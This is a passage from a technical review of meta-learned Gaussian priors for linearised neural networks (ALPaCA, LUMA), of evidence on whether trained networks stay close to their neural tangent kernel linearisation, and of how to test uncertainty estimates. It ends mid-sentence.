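Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, introduced a method called ALPaCA, which treats only the network's last layer as uncertain. The output is h(x)ᵀw, where h(x) holds the last-layer features and w the output weights. The prior on w is Gaussian with mean w₀ and covariance σ²Λ₀⁻¹. The output is linear in w, so the weight-space formulas for a linearised network apply exactly, with h(x) in place of the Jacobian. The training learns w₀, Λ₀ and the weights of all the earlier layers together:

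1. Pick a training task and a random number of its points as context data.
2. Condition on those points.
3. Compute the negative log-likelihood of the task's remaining labels under the resulting predictions.
4. Change w₀, Λ₀ and the earlier weights by gradient descent to reduce it.

Because the conditioning formulas are differentiable, training can pass gradients through them and learn features suited to predicting from a few points. On a new task, the earlier layers stay fixed, and each new observation requires only a small update to the mean and covariance of w. The computation per update depends on the number of features, not on the number of earlier observations.

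On sine curves, with 16 features, one context point gave a good estimate of the curve nearly everywhere, and the uncertainty fell at multiples of half a wavelength from that point, as in the example. Harrison and colleagues also trained a network on the pooled data and added a Bayesian last layer afterwards. Its error bars shrank in the same way, but the curve it estimated was wrong.

They then predicted the motion of simulated robots with varying dimensions, and of human drivers in 1,105 simulator episodes where two cars had to swap lanes. The main comparison was with MAML, which learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. ALPaCA had lower errors than MAML on the sine curves for every number of context points, and the gap was largest when there were few. It improved more slowly on the driving data, possibly because a driver either changes lane or goes straight,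 and one Gaussian can't represent two separate outcomes.

The ordinary Gaussian processes in the comparison used a default squared exponential kernel, and Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that a better prior would probably improve this baseline. Wu (2020), in *ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning*, compared ALPaCA with a method that meta-learns a Gaussian process with a more general kernel. ALPaCA was faster, but the other method, with a squared exponential kernel, was more accurate across the datasets.

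### Learning a prior for all the layers

Park and colleagues extend the approach to every layer with a method called LUMA, first posted in 2022 and published in 2026. It learns the linearisation point θ₀, the prior mean μ of the weight changes and their prior covariance Σ. For a task with context inputs X, the prior predictive distribution of the labels is

y ~ N(f(X;θ₀) + J(X)μ, S), where S = J(X)ΣJ(X)ᵀ + σ²I

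With r = y − f(X;θ₀) − J(X)μ, the formulas for a linearised network give

mean of f(x\*) = f(x\*;θ₀) + J(x\*)μ + J(x\*)ΣJ(X)ᵀS⁻¹r

and the usual posterior variance with kernel J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ.

As mentioned earlier, the published prior mean omits f(x;θ₀). This does little harm if training and prediction both omit it. The output layer is linear, so f(x;θ₀) equals J(x) times a vector containing the output layer's weights at θ₀ and zeros elsewhere, and the learned μ can include that vector. But the published formula for the posterior mean also omits the prior mean and multiplies the kernel terms by y instead of r, which is correct only when the prior mean is zero. In the sine example, this formula would give −3.0 at x = π instead of −1.0.

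*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) keeps the network's output as the prior mean and uses the empirical NTK as the kernel, which amounts to setting μ = 0 and Σ = I. It takes the mean and kernel from a network at selected stages of training on the same problem, so after the first stage they depend on the data. LUMA's prior doesn't depend on the new task's labels.

The loss for one task is the negative log marginal likelihood of its context labels, and training reduces the sum of these losses over tasks. By the chain rule of probability, each task's loss equals the total loss from predicting each label given the ones before it. LUMA and ALPaCA therefore train for nearly the same objective and differ mainly in which weights they treat as uncertain. Park and colleagues show that LUMA restricted to the last layer has the same kernel as ALPaCA, apart from a term for the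 output bias.

The linearised network makes all of LUMA's predictions, both during and after training, so it doesn't have to match the real network away from θ₀. In the sine experiments, the network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons and 1,761 weights. Each weight supplies one feature, and gradient descent shapes these features by moving θ₀. The resulting f(x;θ₀) doesn't have to be a good predictor for any particular task.

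### A small covariance for a large network

Even for 1,761 weights, a full Σ has about 3 million entries. LUMA uses

Σ = Qᵀ diag(s²) Q

where Q has r rows, each a direction in weight space, and s holds r learned standard deviations. Weight changes can then vary only within an r-dimensional subspace around μ. Park and colleagues used r = 10 for the sine curves and r = 100 for a larger image network.

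They choose the directions using the Fisher information matrix, which for this model is the average of J(X)ᵀJ(X)/σ² over the training tasks. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change to the weights has the largest effect on the predictions. The full matrix is as large as Σ, so they multiply it by a few dozen random vectors and recover the leading eigenvectors from the results.

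The Jacobian changes as θ₀ moves, so a subspace found at the start would soon be out of date. LUMA therefore keeps Σ = I for the first half of training, computes Q, and then learns s along with θ₀ and μ. This relies on Fort and colleagues' finding that the kernel changes mostly early in training.

The Fisher matrix doesn't depend on the labels, so it identifies weight changes that strongly affect the outputs, whether or not the tasks differ along those directions. Learning s can switch off a useless direction, but it can't add one that the Fisher matrix left out.

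Park and colleagues compared this choice with Σ = I and with r random directions. On sine curves, both low-rank versions beat the identity, whose learned covariance function didn't resemble the family's. On images, the random subspace did worse than MAML, while the identity did about as well as the Fisher subspace. Only the Fisher subspace worked well on both.

All versions learned a similar mean function for the sine curves, a cosine with amplitude 1.5 and offset 1. Park and colleagues compare this with a theoretical amplitude of 2.5, which is roughly the average amplitude of the individual curves. Because curves with different phases partly cancel when averaged, the family's mean has amplitude 1.62, so the learned prior was better than they reported.

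### Several families of tasks

If some training tasks are sine curves and others are straight lines, one Gaussian process describes neither family well. LUMA can use a mixture of several Gaussian processes, each with its own μ and s. They all share θ₀ and Q, so LUMA computes the Jacobian features only once. The likelihood of a task's context data is the average of its likelihoods under the separate Gaussian processes. Training on this likelihood sorts the tasks into families without family labels.

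The exact prediction for a new task would weight each Gaussian process by how well it fits the context data. LUMA instead picks the most likely one and ignores the others, which works well if the context data make the family clear. Suppose the lines are y = bx with b uniform between −1 and 1, and the only label is 0.5 at x = 2. If each Gaussian process has the true mean and covariance of its family, the task has a 61% probability of being a line and a 39% probability of being a sine curve. LUMA would choose the line and predict −0.50 at x = −2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the prediction for sine curves there has mean 0.17 and standard deviation 1.02. LUMA can therefore be much too confident when it has very few points.

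### Accuracy

Park and colleagues tested LUMA against several other meta-learning methods. Neural processes are networks that take in the context data and output predictions directly. Deep kernel transfer, from *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels*, learns a network whose features feed into an ordinary kernel, then conditions the resulting Gaussian process on the new task. The image task was to predict an object's orientation from a picture, given other pictures of the same object with known angles. Each table cell gives the error with 5 context points, then with 10. The error is the mean squared error for curves and the average angle error for images.

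| Method | Sines | Sines, 10 training tasks | Sines and lines | Image orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 0.0026 / 0.0015 | 0.020 / 0.011 | 0.0024 / 0.0012 | 18.94° / 7.68° |
| Conditional neural process | 0.0485 / 0.0189 | 1.98 / 1.58 | 0.140 / 0.031 | 22.31° / 19.70° |
| Transformer neural process | 0.1324 / 0.0186 | 2.52 / 1.64 | 0.125 / 0.020 | 89° / 90° |
| Deep kernel transfer | 3.27 / 0.21 | 3.49 / 0.30 | 2.48 / 0.18 | 21.32° / 3.92° |

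LUMA's errors on the sine curves are close to the best possible. A method given the features sin x and cos x would have an average squared error of about 0.0014 with 5 noisy points and 0.0006 with 10. Always predicting the family's mean curve would give an error of about 3.0. With 5 points, deep kernel transfer did worse than that, and with only 10 training tasks the neural processes were not much better.

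The result with 10 training tasks is the most impressive, because LUMA's error rose only to 0.020 while the others nearly failed. The mixture also helped when data were scarce. With sines and lines together, a single Gaussian process had an error of 0.0454 with 5 points, about 19 times the mixture's, but only 0.0027 with 10 points.

The image results are less favourable to LUMA. Its lead over deep kernel transfer at 5 points was within the uncertainty, with 95% intervals of ±3.28° and ±1.84°. At 10 points its error was almost twice that of deep kernel transfer, and at 15 points it was 5.16° against 1.79°. The transformer's error was about what random guessing would give (90°), so it probably failed to train, and beating it isn't informative.

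These benchmarks are small, and Park and colleagues say that larger ones remain to be tried. They also gave the model the true noise level on the curves, which people rarely know in practice. The comparison omits ALPaCA, so the results don't show whether uncertainty in the earlier layers helps. In the sine family, a last layer with the right two features would be enough. LUMA is limited to regression because it relies on the closed-form likelihood.

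### Recognising an unfamiliar task

A learned prior can give misleading predictions if the new task is unlike the training tasks. The error bars don't reveal this, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels. The likelihood of the context data does depend on them, so LUMA also uses its training loss, which is based on that likelihood, to detect unfamiliar tasks. A high loss indicates that the task is unfamiliar.

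In the sine family with context inputs 0 and π, every curve satisfies f(0) + f(π) = 2, so the labels should add up to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.07 from noise. The labels from the line y = 0.5x add up to 1.57, which is six standard deviations away and reduces the likelihood by a factor of about one hundred million. But the line y = 0.64x satisfies the constraint, because its labels are about 0 and 2. These also match the curve 1 − cos x, which isn't in the family because no member goes below 1 at x = 0, but a Gaussian can't represent that limit. A third context point would usually rule out the line, but not the curve.

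Park and colleagues evaluated the test with the same kind of detection score used for unfamiliar images, applied to whole tasks. After training on sines, with lines and parabolas as the unfamiliar tasks, LUMA scored 1.000 with 5 context points, and the neural processes scored 0.996 or more. After training on sines and lines, with parabolas as the unfamiliar tasks, LUMA scored 0.994 with 5 points and 1.000 with 10. The neural processes scored only 0.51 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Deep kernel transfer scored 0.20 and 0.42, so it usually rated the parabolas as more familiar than the training tasks. One likely reason is that the method's kernel favoured smooth functions, and a shallow parabola is smoother than most of the sine curves.

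The mixture makes a large difference, but the test was easy because the noise was small and a parabola looks very different from a sine or a line. A harder test would use sine curves with a slightly different frequency. Neither the detection scores nor the squared errors show whether the error bars have the right width.

The test can also miss unfamiliar inputs that have plausible labels, because LUMA, like ALPaCA, models the labels given the inputs but not the inputs themselves. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019) states this restriction for ALPaCA.

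### Learned priors without linearisation

In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a Gaussian prior over the weights of the real network. The posterior has no closed form, so they also train small helper networks that turn each context point into artificial observations for every layer. Each layer's weights then have an explicit Gaussian posterior given the weights of the earlier layers. Functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the training functions, which included sawtooth waves and simulated heart signals.

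They say their results suggest that LUMA's mixture of priors is unnecessary. That holds for their own model, because a nonlinear network with Gaussian weights can produce several distinct kinds of function. LUMA linearises its network, so Gaussian weights give a single Gaussian process, and it needs the mixture to represent several kinds.

Their method gives up exact inference, and they found that prediction quality varied considerably between approximate inference methods, even with a learned prior. They also found that a learned prior can overfit when there are few training tasks. With two tasks, a prior with 80% of its parameters learned and the rest fixed at standard values did better than a fully learned one.

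*Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification* (2026) makes the prior much smaller by describing each task with a short random vector, which a learned function converts into the network's weights. After training on 1,000 sine curves, functions drawn from this prior resembled the training curves.

### Specifying the prior over functions directly

Without a collection of tasks, one can still write down a prior by hand. The entries of Σ have no obvious meaning, but a person may know that a function is smooth or repeats every year, and a Gaussian process kernel can express that. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, build such a prior into the linearised Laplace approximation. They choose a mean function m and kernel k, and replace the usual penalty on the weights with

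½ (f(C;θ) − m(C))ᵀ k(C,C)⁻¹ (f(C;θ) − m(C))

where C is a fresh random set of unlabelled inputs at each training step. The penalty is large when the network's outputs at C form a pattern that the chosen Gaussian process makes improbable. After training, they linearise the network at the trained weights θ̂. The weight prior then has the precision matrix J(C)ᵀk(C,C)⁻¹J(C), computed with a larger set C, in place of λI. In effect, this keeps the part of the chosen prior that the Jacobian features can express and drops the rest.

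They tested it on monthly carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using a kernel known to suit the data. The mean squared error was 8.9, against 28.3 for the standard Laplace approximation and 35.7 for a Gaussian process with the same kernel. However, the labels had a much higher likelihood under the Gaussian process, because the networks underestimated the noise. When predicting ocean currents from drifting buoys, the method had an error of 0.017, against 0.032 for the standard Laplace approximation and 0.013 for the Gaussian process. The prior acts only where C has points, so a periodic kernel gives functions that repeat only within that region. Weber and colleagues include the method in their *laplax* software.

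A further difficulty for variational methods with function priors is that they need the KL divergence between the network's distribution over functions and the prior, which measures how far the first is from the second. This divergence is infinite for most Gaussian process priors of interest. For example, a linearised network with P weights can produce only a P-dimensional family of functions, and a prior such as the squared exponential gives any such family probability zero. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) proposes a modified divergence that stays finite. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) linearises the network around the mean weights, which gives its distribution over functions an explicit mean and covariance. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*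 (2025) instead adjusts the activation function and weight prior of a wide network with one hidden layer until its random functions match a chosen Gaussian process.

Rochussen and Fortuin object that Gaussian process priors of this kind reduce Bayesian deep learning to approximate Gaussian process inference, and that even priors designed to avoid this are usually poor models of real data. The carbon dioxide result partly answers them, since the network had a much lower squared error than the Gaussian process whose kernel it used. But that kernel came from people who already understood the data, whereas LUMA and ALPaCA need only examples of related tasks.

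## Do trained networks stay close to their linearisation? 2018 to 2026

LUMA does not need the real network to agree with its linearisation, but other results do. For example, the mean of an ensemble of trained networks matches the NTK-GP posterior mean only if each network learns about the same function as its linearisation at the random starting weights. The theorems of 2018 and 2019 guarantee this when the dataset is fixed, the learning rate is small and the network is wide enough. People usually train narrower networks on more data with larger learning rates, and many experiments have tested how well the approximation holds under these conditions.

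### Laziness is a matter of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced lazy training to the scale of a model's output rather than to its width. They compared two effects of one small gradient step of size η. Write r for the errors at the start, J for the Jacobian over the training inputs and H for the second derivatives of the outputs, with ‖·‖ for the size of each. The step lowers the squared loss by a fraction of about 2η‖J‖² and changes the Jacobian by a fraction of at most about η‖r‖‖H‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the Jacobian changes much, which happens when

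κ = ‖r‖·‖H‖/‖J‖²

is far below 1.

We can subtract the model's starting output, so that it begins at zero, and multiply the result by α. The starting errors are then the labels for any α, but J and H are both multiplied by α, so κ is divided by α. A large enough α makes almost any differentiable model lazy, even one with two weights.

Suppose the rescaled version of a·tanh(bx), linearised at a = b = 1, has to output 1 at x = 1. The smallest weight change that achieves this in the linear approximation has length 1.15/α. With the new weights, the rescaled model itself outputs 1.074 for α = 1, 1.013 for α = 10 and 1.001 for α = 100. Rescaling multiplies the empirical NTK by α², so a large α gives a very broad Gaussian process prior over functions, under which a tiny weight change can fit any reasonable label.

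Increasing the width has the same effect only with the right normalisation. For a network with N hidden neurons whose summed output is multiplied by s, Chizat and colleagues showed that κ is on average at most of order 1/√N + 1/(sN). With s = 1/√N, as in the NTK parametrisation, both terms vanish as N grows. With s = 1/N, the second term doesn't shrink, so increasing the width alone doesn't guarantee lazy training.

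Chizat, Oyallon and Bach also measured how much accuracy is lost when training is lazy, meaning that the network stays close to its linearisation. They trained networks with 50 hidden neurons to imitate a network with three, using 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. Larger starting weights made training lazier, and the test loss rose until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. They then trained widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training. When they made training lazy by multiplying the networks' outputs by α = 10⁷, accuracy fell to 61.7% and 56.7%, well below the 82% to 84% of linear methods that use fixed features.

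But the lazy networks also classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images correctly, although they had far more weights than labels. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's eigenvalues differ so much in size that gradient descent barely begins to learn the patterns with small eigenvalues. The exact NTK-GP formula avoids this problem by solving the equations directly. The experiment is good evidence that lazy training of standard networks works badly, but it understates how well the corresponding prior could do.

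### Finite, linearised and infinite networks

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, solved the kernel equations exactly and compared the two infinite-width kernels with real networks on CIFAR-10, using the squared loss and a small learning rate. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. Some convolutional networks passed every image position separately to the last layer ("flattened"), and others averaged over the positions first ("pooled"). The table gives test accuracy in the NTK parametrisation.

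| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Analytic NTK | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 85.2% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The fully connected networks behaved as the theory predicts. A single network did much worse than the kernel because it kept part of its random initial function, and averaging 64 networks removed the difference. The pooled networks beat both kernels even without averaging, so something happened during their training that a fixed kernel doesn't capture.

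Part of the loss in accuracy came from gradient descent. Linearised networks with pooling reached only about 70% after more than 10 million training steps, compared with 77.0% for the exact NTK prediction. Pooling worsens the kernel's conditioning by a factor of 1,024, the number of pixels in an image.

Common training practices took the networks further from the kernels. Learning rates above the threshold in the 2019 theorem let the network move away from its starting region. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards θ₀, so it doesn't correspond to observation noise in the NTK-GP. Combining a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7% to 77.5%, more than ten points above either kernel. The same combination raised the fully connected network's accuracy only to 55.4%, still below both of its kernels.

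Lee and colleagues also found that the NNGP kernel K usually did better than the NTK Θ after they tuned the noise variance for each, and that K took about half the memory and computation. This is a reason to try K first if you want a fixed prior computed from the architecture.

### How fast the kernel changes

A network that departs from its linearisation at θ₀ may still stay close to a linearisation taken later in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested this with a small residual network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the change in the empirical NTK as one minus the cosine similarity between its matrices at two points in training, so rescaling the whole kernel doesn't count as a change.

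The kernel changed fastest during the first two or three passes through the data, then at a slower, steady rate. The same pattern appeared in a repeat run with a constant learning rate, which suggests that the usual reductions in learning rate did not cause it.

In a separate test, they trained the real network for some number of passes, linearised it there, and then trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four passes gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the random start. Linearising after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same error as training the real network for all 200. They chose when to stop the linearised training by looking at the test error, so the errors reported for the linearised network are somewhat too low.

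The real network beat the linearised version even when its training continued from the switching point at the lowest workable learning rate, but only if the switch came within the first few passes through the data. The theorems that guarantee agreement require a very wide network as well as small steps, and ResNet20 is narrow.

The early phase also determined which low-loss region training ended in. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three passes through the data ended in separate regions, with higher loss along the straight line between them. Copies made later ended in the same region. A linearisation taken after this phase can describe the final region well, but not the others that the network could have reached.

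### The kernel turns towards the labels

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, studied what the kernel learns as it changes. They measured alignment, the average of y(x)Θ(x,x′)y(x′) over pairs of inputs. Under the Gaussian process prior, this is the variance of the average of y(x)f(x), so it measures how much functions drawn from the prior vary along the pattern of the labels.

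As a small convolutional network trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the 50 leading eigenvectors of its empirical NTK accounted for a growing share of the labels. The researchers then kept the images but replaced the labels with the signs of the starting kernel's 500th eigenvector. During training, the kernel's alignment with this target grew far more than its alignment with any other of the first 1,000 eigenvectors. In effect, training raised the prior variance along the pattern the network was fitting.

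Linearising a network at its trained weights does not always help. When the labels came from the 400th eigenvector, a ResNet18 linearised at its trained weights fitted the training labels much faster than one linearised at the start, but its test accuracy was much lower. The trained kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that didn't carry over to new images. Using such a kernel as a prior for the same labels would make the fit look far more plausible than it should.

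The linearised networks did better than the real ones on all the tasks built from the starting kernel's eigenvectors. The real networks did much better on another set of tasks, where the label depended on which side of a plane an input fell. In both sets, the tasks that were harder for the linearised networks were largely the ones that were harder for the real networks. The NTK can therefore be useful for ranking tasks by difficulty even when it predicts accuracy badly.

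### More data widens the gap

Comparing two methods' accuracy at one dataset size can mislead, because their ranking can reverse as the dataset grows. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared learning curves. They assumed test error falls as n^(−β) for n training examples, and estimated β for a convolutional network, its empirical NTK at initialisation and its analytic NTK. The task was to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. All three methods used the same optimiser and the NTK parametrisation, so they would agree at infinite width.

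| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Analytic NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The difference in β persisted in other settings. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262, and one three times higher gave 0.333. The real network also stayed ahead without momentum, random batches or early stopping.

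They then fixed the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network. Its error fell at first, then rose towards that of the analytic NTK. The effect was stronger in a second task with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. The empirical NTK's error fell steadily with width towards the same limit. So very wide networks converged to the kernel's predictions, consistent with the theorems, but became less accurate as they did so.

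A kernel taken from a trained network closed only part of the gap. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, then used each network's kernel to fit 500 images. The kernels improved as the networks trained on more data, but a kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images still had a worse exponent than the network itself. The kernel also kept improving through most of training, whereas for ResNet20 a kernel from less than halfway through training did as well as the finished network.

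Vyas and colleagues note that a network is equivalent to its NTK only when its width is much larger than the number of training examples. In nearly all practical problems the width is much smaller, even when the network has enough weights to fit every label.

### Feature learning depends on the parametrisation

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that whether an infinitely wide network can learn features depends on its parametrisation. They considered every way of scaling the weights, their initial variance and the learning rate by powers of the width. Apart from choices that make training diverge or leave the network's function unchanged, each one gives either the kernel regime or feature learning in the limit. By their definition, a network learns features if training changes the activations of its hidden neurons by an amount that doesn't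 vanish as the width grows.

In the one-hidden-layer tanh network, dividing the sum by √N makes each weight move less as the network widens. If we divide by N instead, each derivative is smaller by a factor of √N. Under the linear approximation, raising the output at x = 1 by 1 then moves each weight by about 0.76 at every width. The weights start at a typical size of 1, so these moves change the hidden neurons substantially, and the linear approximation stays poor however wide the network is. The learning rate also has to grow in proportion to N to keep training from taking longer as the network widens.

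Yang and Hu found that networks do not learn features in the infinite-width limit under either the NTK parametrisation or the standard one, and called this a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of real networks. They proposed the maximal update parametrisation (µP) as a remedy. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* explains that µP lets every layer learn features, and that scaling any layer up by a further power of the width would make its activity or its updates blow up. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) adds that this analysis keeps depth fixed as width grows. Yang and Hu tested µP's infinite-width limit on Word2Vec, which learns vectors that represent words, and on learning from a few examples, and found it a good model of how networks learn features.

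Under µP, the Gaussian process construction loses both its random starting function and the fixed kernel used for conditioning. In the tanh network divided by N, the starting function has variance 0.394/N at x = 1, so it vanishes in the limit. Width alone therefore does not produce the NTK-GP, which is the limit of trained networks under one family of choices.

### How wide is wide enough?

Even in the NTK parametrisation, the theory can require extreme widths. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) checked a condition from earlier work on natural gradient descent, an optimiser that uses curvature to choose its steps. The condition is that the Jacobian changes by no more than √λ/6 anywhere within a distance of 3‖r‖/√λ from the initial weights, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial empirical NTK and r is again the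 vector of initial errors. This keeps the smallest eigenvalue at at least 69% of its initial value, so the network continues to learn every pattern in the labels at a reasonable speed.

They drew random weights at that distance, measured how much the Jacobian changed, and divided this by the largest permitted change. A network with one hidden layer and only 16 training points in two dimensions failed this test at every width up to 10⁷. The change in the Jacobian shrank as the width to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times the width. Deeper networks on the same data also failed. For a wide residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large, and using more images made it worse.

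The condition is sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary, and it is strict, because a linearised network never has to move further than ‖r‖/√λ to fit its labels, while the test checks points three times as far away in random directions. Realistic networks fail the test, so this guarantee doesn't cover them, though gradient descent may still stay in the region where the approximation is good. The same paper gives more direct evidence in a regression example, where a three-layer network of width 128 and its infinite-width Gaussian process predicted very different functions. Making the network ten times wider reduced the difference only a little.

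Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the claimed equivalence between trained networks and NTK regression in a setting that should favour it. They drew functions from a Gaussian process whose kernel was the analytic NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Each of the 50 trials had 1,000 points with 15 input variables, and two-thirds of the points were used for training. Networks of width 10,000 had a root-mean-square error of 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, a 7% reduction. Regression with the matching NTKs gave 0.063 at both depths, as did regression with the NNGP kernels.

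The NTK was bound to perform better here because it generated the data, but the size of the gap is more interesting. A single network also keeps part of its random starting function, but in theory this adds no more variance than the NTK-GP posterior has. A fully trained, infinitely wide network should therefore have an error of at most √2 × 0.063 = 0.089, less than half of what Liu and colleagues measured. Incomplete training is a plausible cause, as it was for the linearised pooled networks. In the 2019 experiments by Lee, Xiao and colleagues, networks of width 8,192 matched the formulas, but with only 128 training examples.

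### Features in the kernel regime

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that "no feature learning" is too strong a description of the kernel regime. As the width grows, the change in each hidden neuron's activity shrinks to zero, but they found that the size of the whole layer's change does not. For example, if each of N neurons changes by 1/√N, the vector of changes has length √(N × 1/N) = 1 at any width. They also prove that, with probability 1, the last hidden layer changes during training.

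Their observation is compatible with Yang and Hu's theorem because the two measure change differently. The layer's activity is a vector of length about √N, so a change of length 1 is a fraction of it that shrinks to zero as N grows. The better definition depends on the purpose, and the choice does not affect the predictions.

Studies of trained networks outside the kernel regime have found learned features in their kernels. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers modulo 29, a task that networks were known to solve with sine and cosine waves. The 56 leading eigenvectors of the trained network's empirical NTK spanned almost exactly the waves of the two inputs, and the next 56 spanned the waves of their sum and difference. The first group was present before training, while the second appeared during training,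 and its alignment with the waves of the sum rose fastest around when the network suddenly began to generalise. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the model's activations did.

Theorists have also begun to use the trained Jacobian. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error for a network trained with weight decay, when the test uses new noisy labels at the same inputs. The bound depends on an effective number of directions in weight space, calculated from the Jacobian and the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. For a model that is linear in its weights, this reduces to a standard formula for kernel regression. The paper uses the trained Jacobian instead of the initial kernel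 because the feature geometry can change substantially during training.

### Where the approximation is good

Linearising a network at its random initialisation works best when the dataset is small relative to the width. On the two-class version of CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that real and linearised networks had similar accuracy when the training set was small, but that in some architectures the gap became large as the training set grew. The weights also moved less when there were fewer examples to fit, which keeps the error of the linear approximation small. Fully connected networks are another favourable case, since the average of 64 of them matched the NTK on all of CIFAR-10's training data.

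Linearising at trained weights works in more settings than linearising at initialisation. The late-switching results of Fort and colleagues support this, as does the 56-layer network of Maddox and colleagues, which stayed almost as accurate after linearisation. Both results use the data the network was trained on. For fine-tuning on a new task, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a reason to expect linearisation to work well when the new labels resemble the old ones. The trained kernel is strongly aligned with such labels, so a small change to the weights can fit them.

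With independent unit-variance weight changes and no noise, the shortest weight change that fits the residuals r in the linearised network has squared length rᵀΘ̂⁻¹r, where Θ̂ is the empirical NTK over the context inputs. The same quantity appears in the log marginal likelihood as the penalty for a poor fit. For a given kernel matrix, labels that are more probable under the prior therefore need smaller weight changes.

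For the two-weight tanh network at (1, 1), the linearisation is accurate after a short weight change but not after a long one. Raising the linearised outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 by 1 each requires a weight change of length 1.16. With the new weights, the real network outputs 1.81 and 1.93, close to the targets of 1.76 and 1.96. Raising the first output by 1 and lowering the second by 1 requires a weight change of length 6.10. The linearised network fits these targets, 1.76 and −0.04, exactly, but the real network outputs −0.89 at both inputs.

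## Are the uncertainties right? Tests from 2023 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far compare predictions, which depend on the posterior mean. The error bars need separate tests, because an accurate mean doesn't show that they are the right size. If we multiply the kernel and the noise variance by the same constant c, it cancels in the formula for the mean, but the posterior variance is multiplied by c.

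### Testing a variance

Researchers usually test the mean by measuring its error on held-out data. They test the variance by comparing those errors with the predicted uncertainty. Coverage tests check whether about 90% of held-out labels fall inside the 90% intervals. Another test divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and squares the result, which should average close to 1. Ranking tests check whether the most uncertain predictions tend to have the largest errors.

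A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it gives every prediction an error bar of the same well-chosen width, it passes the coverage test, but its error bars can't separate easy predictions from hard ones. If its error bars rank the predictions perfectly but are ten times too narrow, it passes only the ranking test.

People also mean different things by uncertainty. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) distinguish data variability (how much a prediction would change with a fresh training set) from procedural variability (how much it would change with different random starting weights). They use a frequentist standard, under which 90% of the 90% intervals should contain the target over many repeated experiments.

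The spread of an ordinary deep ensemble measures only procedural variability. In the ReLU example with noise variance 0.5, the random starting weights contribute 0.683 to the variance of a trained network's output at x\*, and label noise contributes 0.071. Averaging ten networks reduces the contribution from the starting weights to 0.068 but doesn't change the contribution from label noise.

Huang and colleagues remove procedural variability with one extra network. It starts from the same weights as the main network and trains on the same inputs, but with every label set to zero. In the kernel regime, the trained main network predicts f₀(x\*) + w(y − f₀(X)) and the extra one predicts f₀(x\*) − w f₀(X). Their difference is wy, the average of an infinitely large ensemble. Combined with data resampling, this method gives confidence intervals from as few as four trained networks.

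The NTK-GP posterior variance in the same example is 1.645, more than twice the combined variance from the labels and the starting weights. It measures the spread of functions that are plausible under the prior, not how much predictions vary when someone repeats the training, so a correctly calculated posterior can still fail a test of frequentist coverage.

### Error bars that ignore the labels

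With a fixed kernel and noise variance, a Gaussian process gives the same error bars whatever the labels are, but the labels can still set the overall scale. The marginal likelihood is highest when we multiply the kernel and noise variance by

c = rᵀS⁻¹r/n

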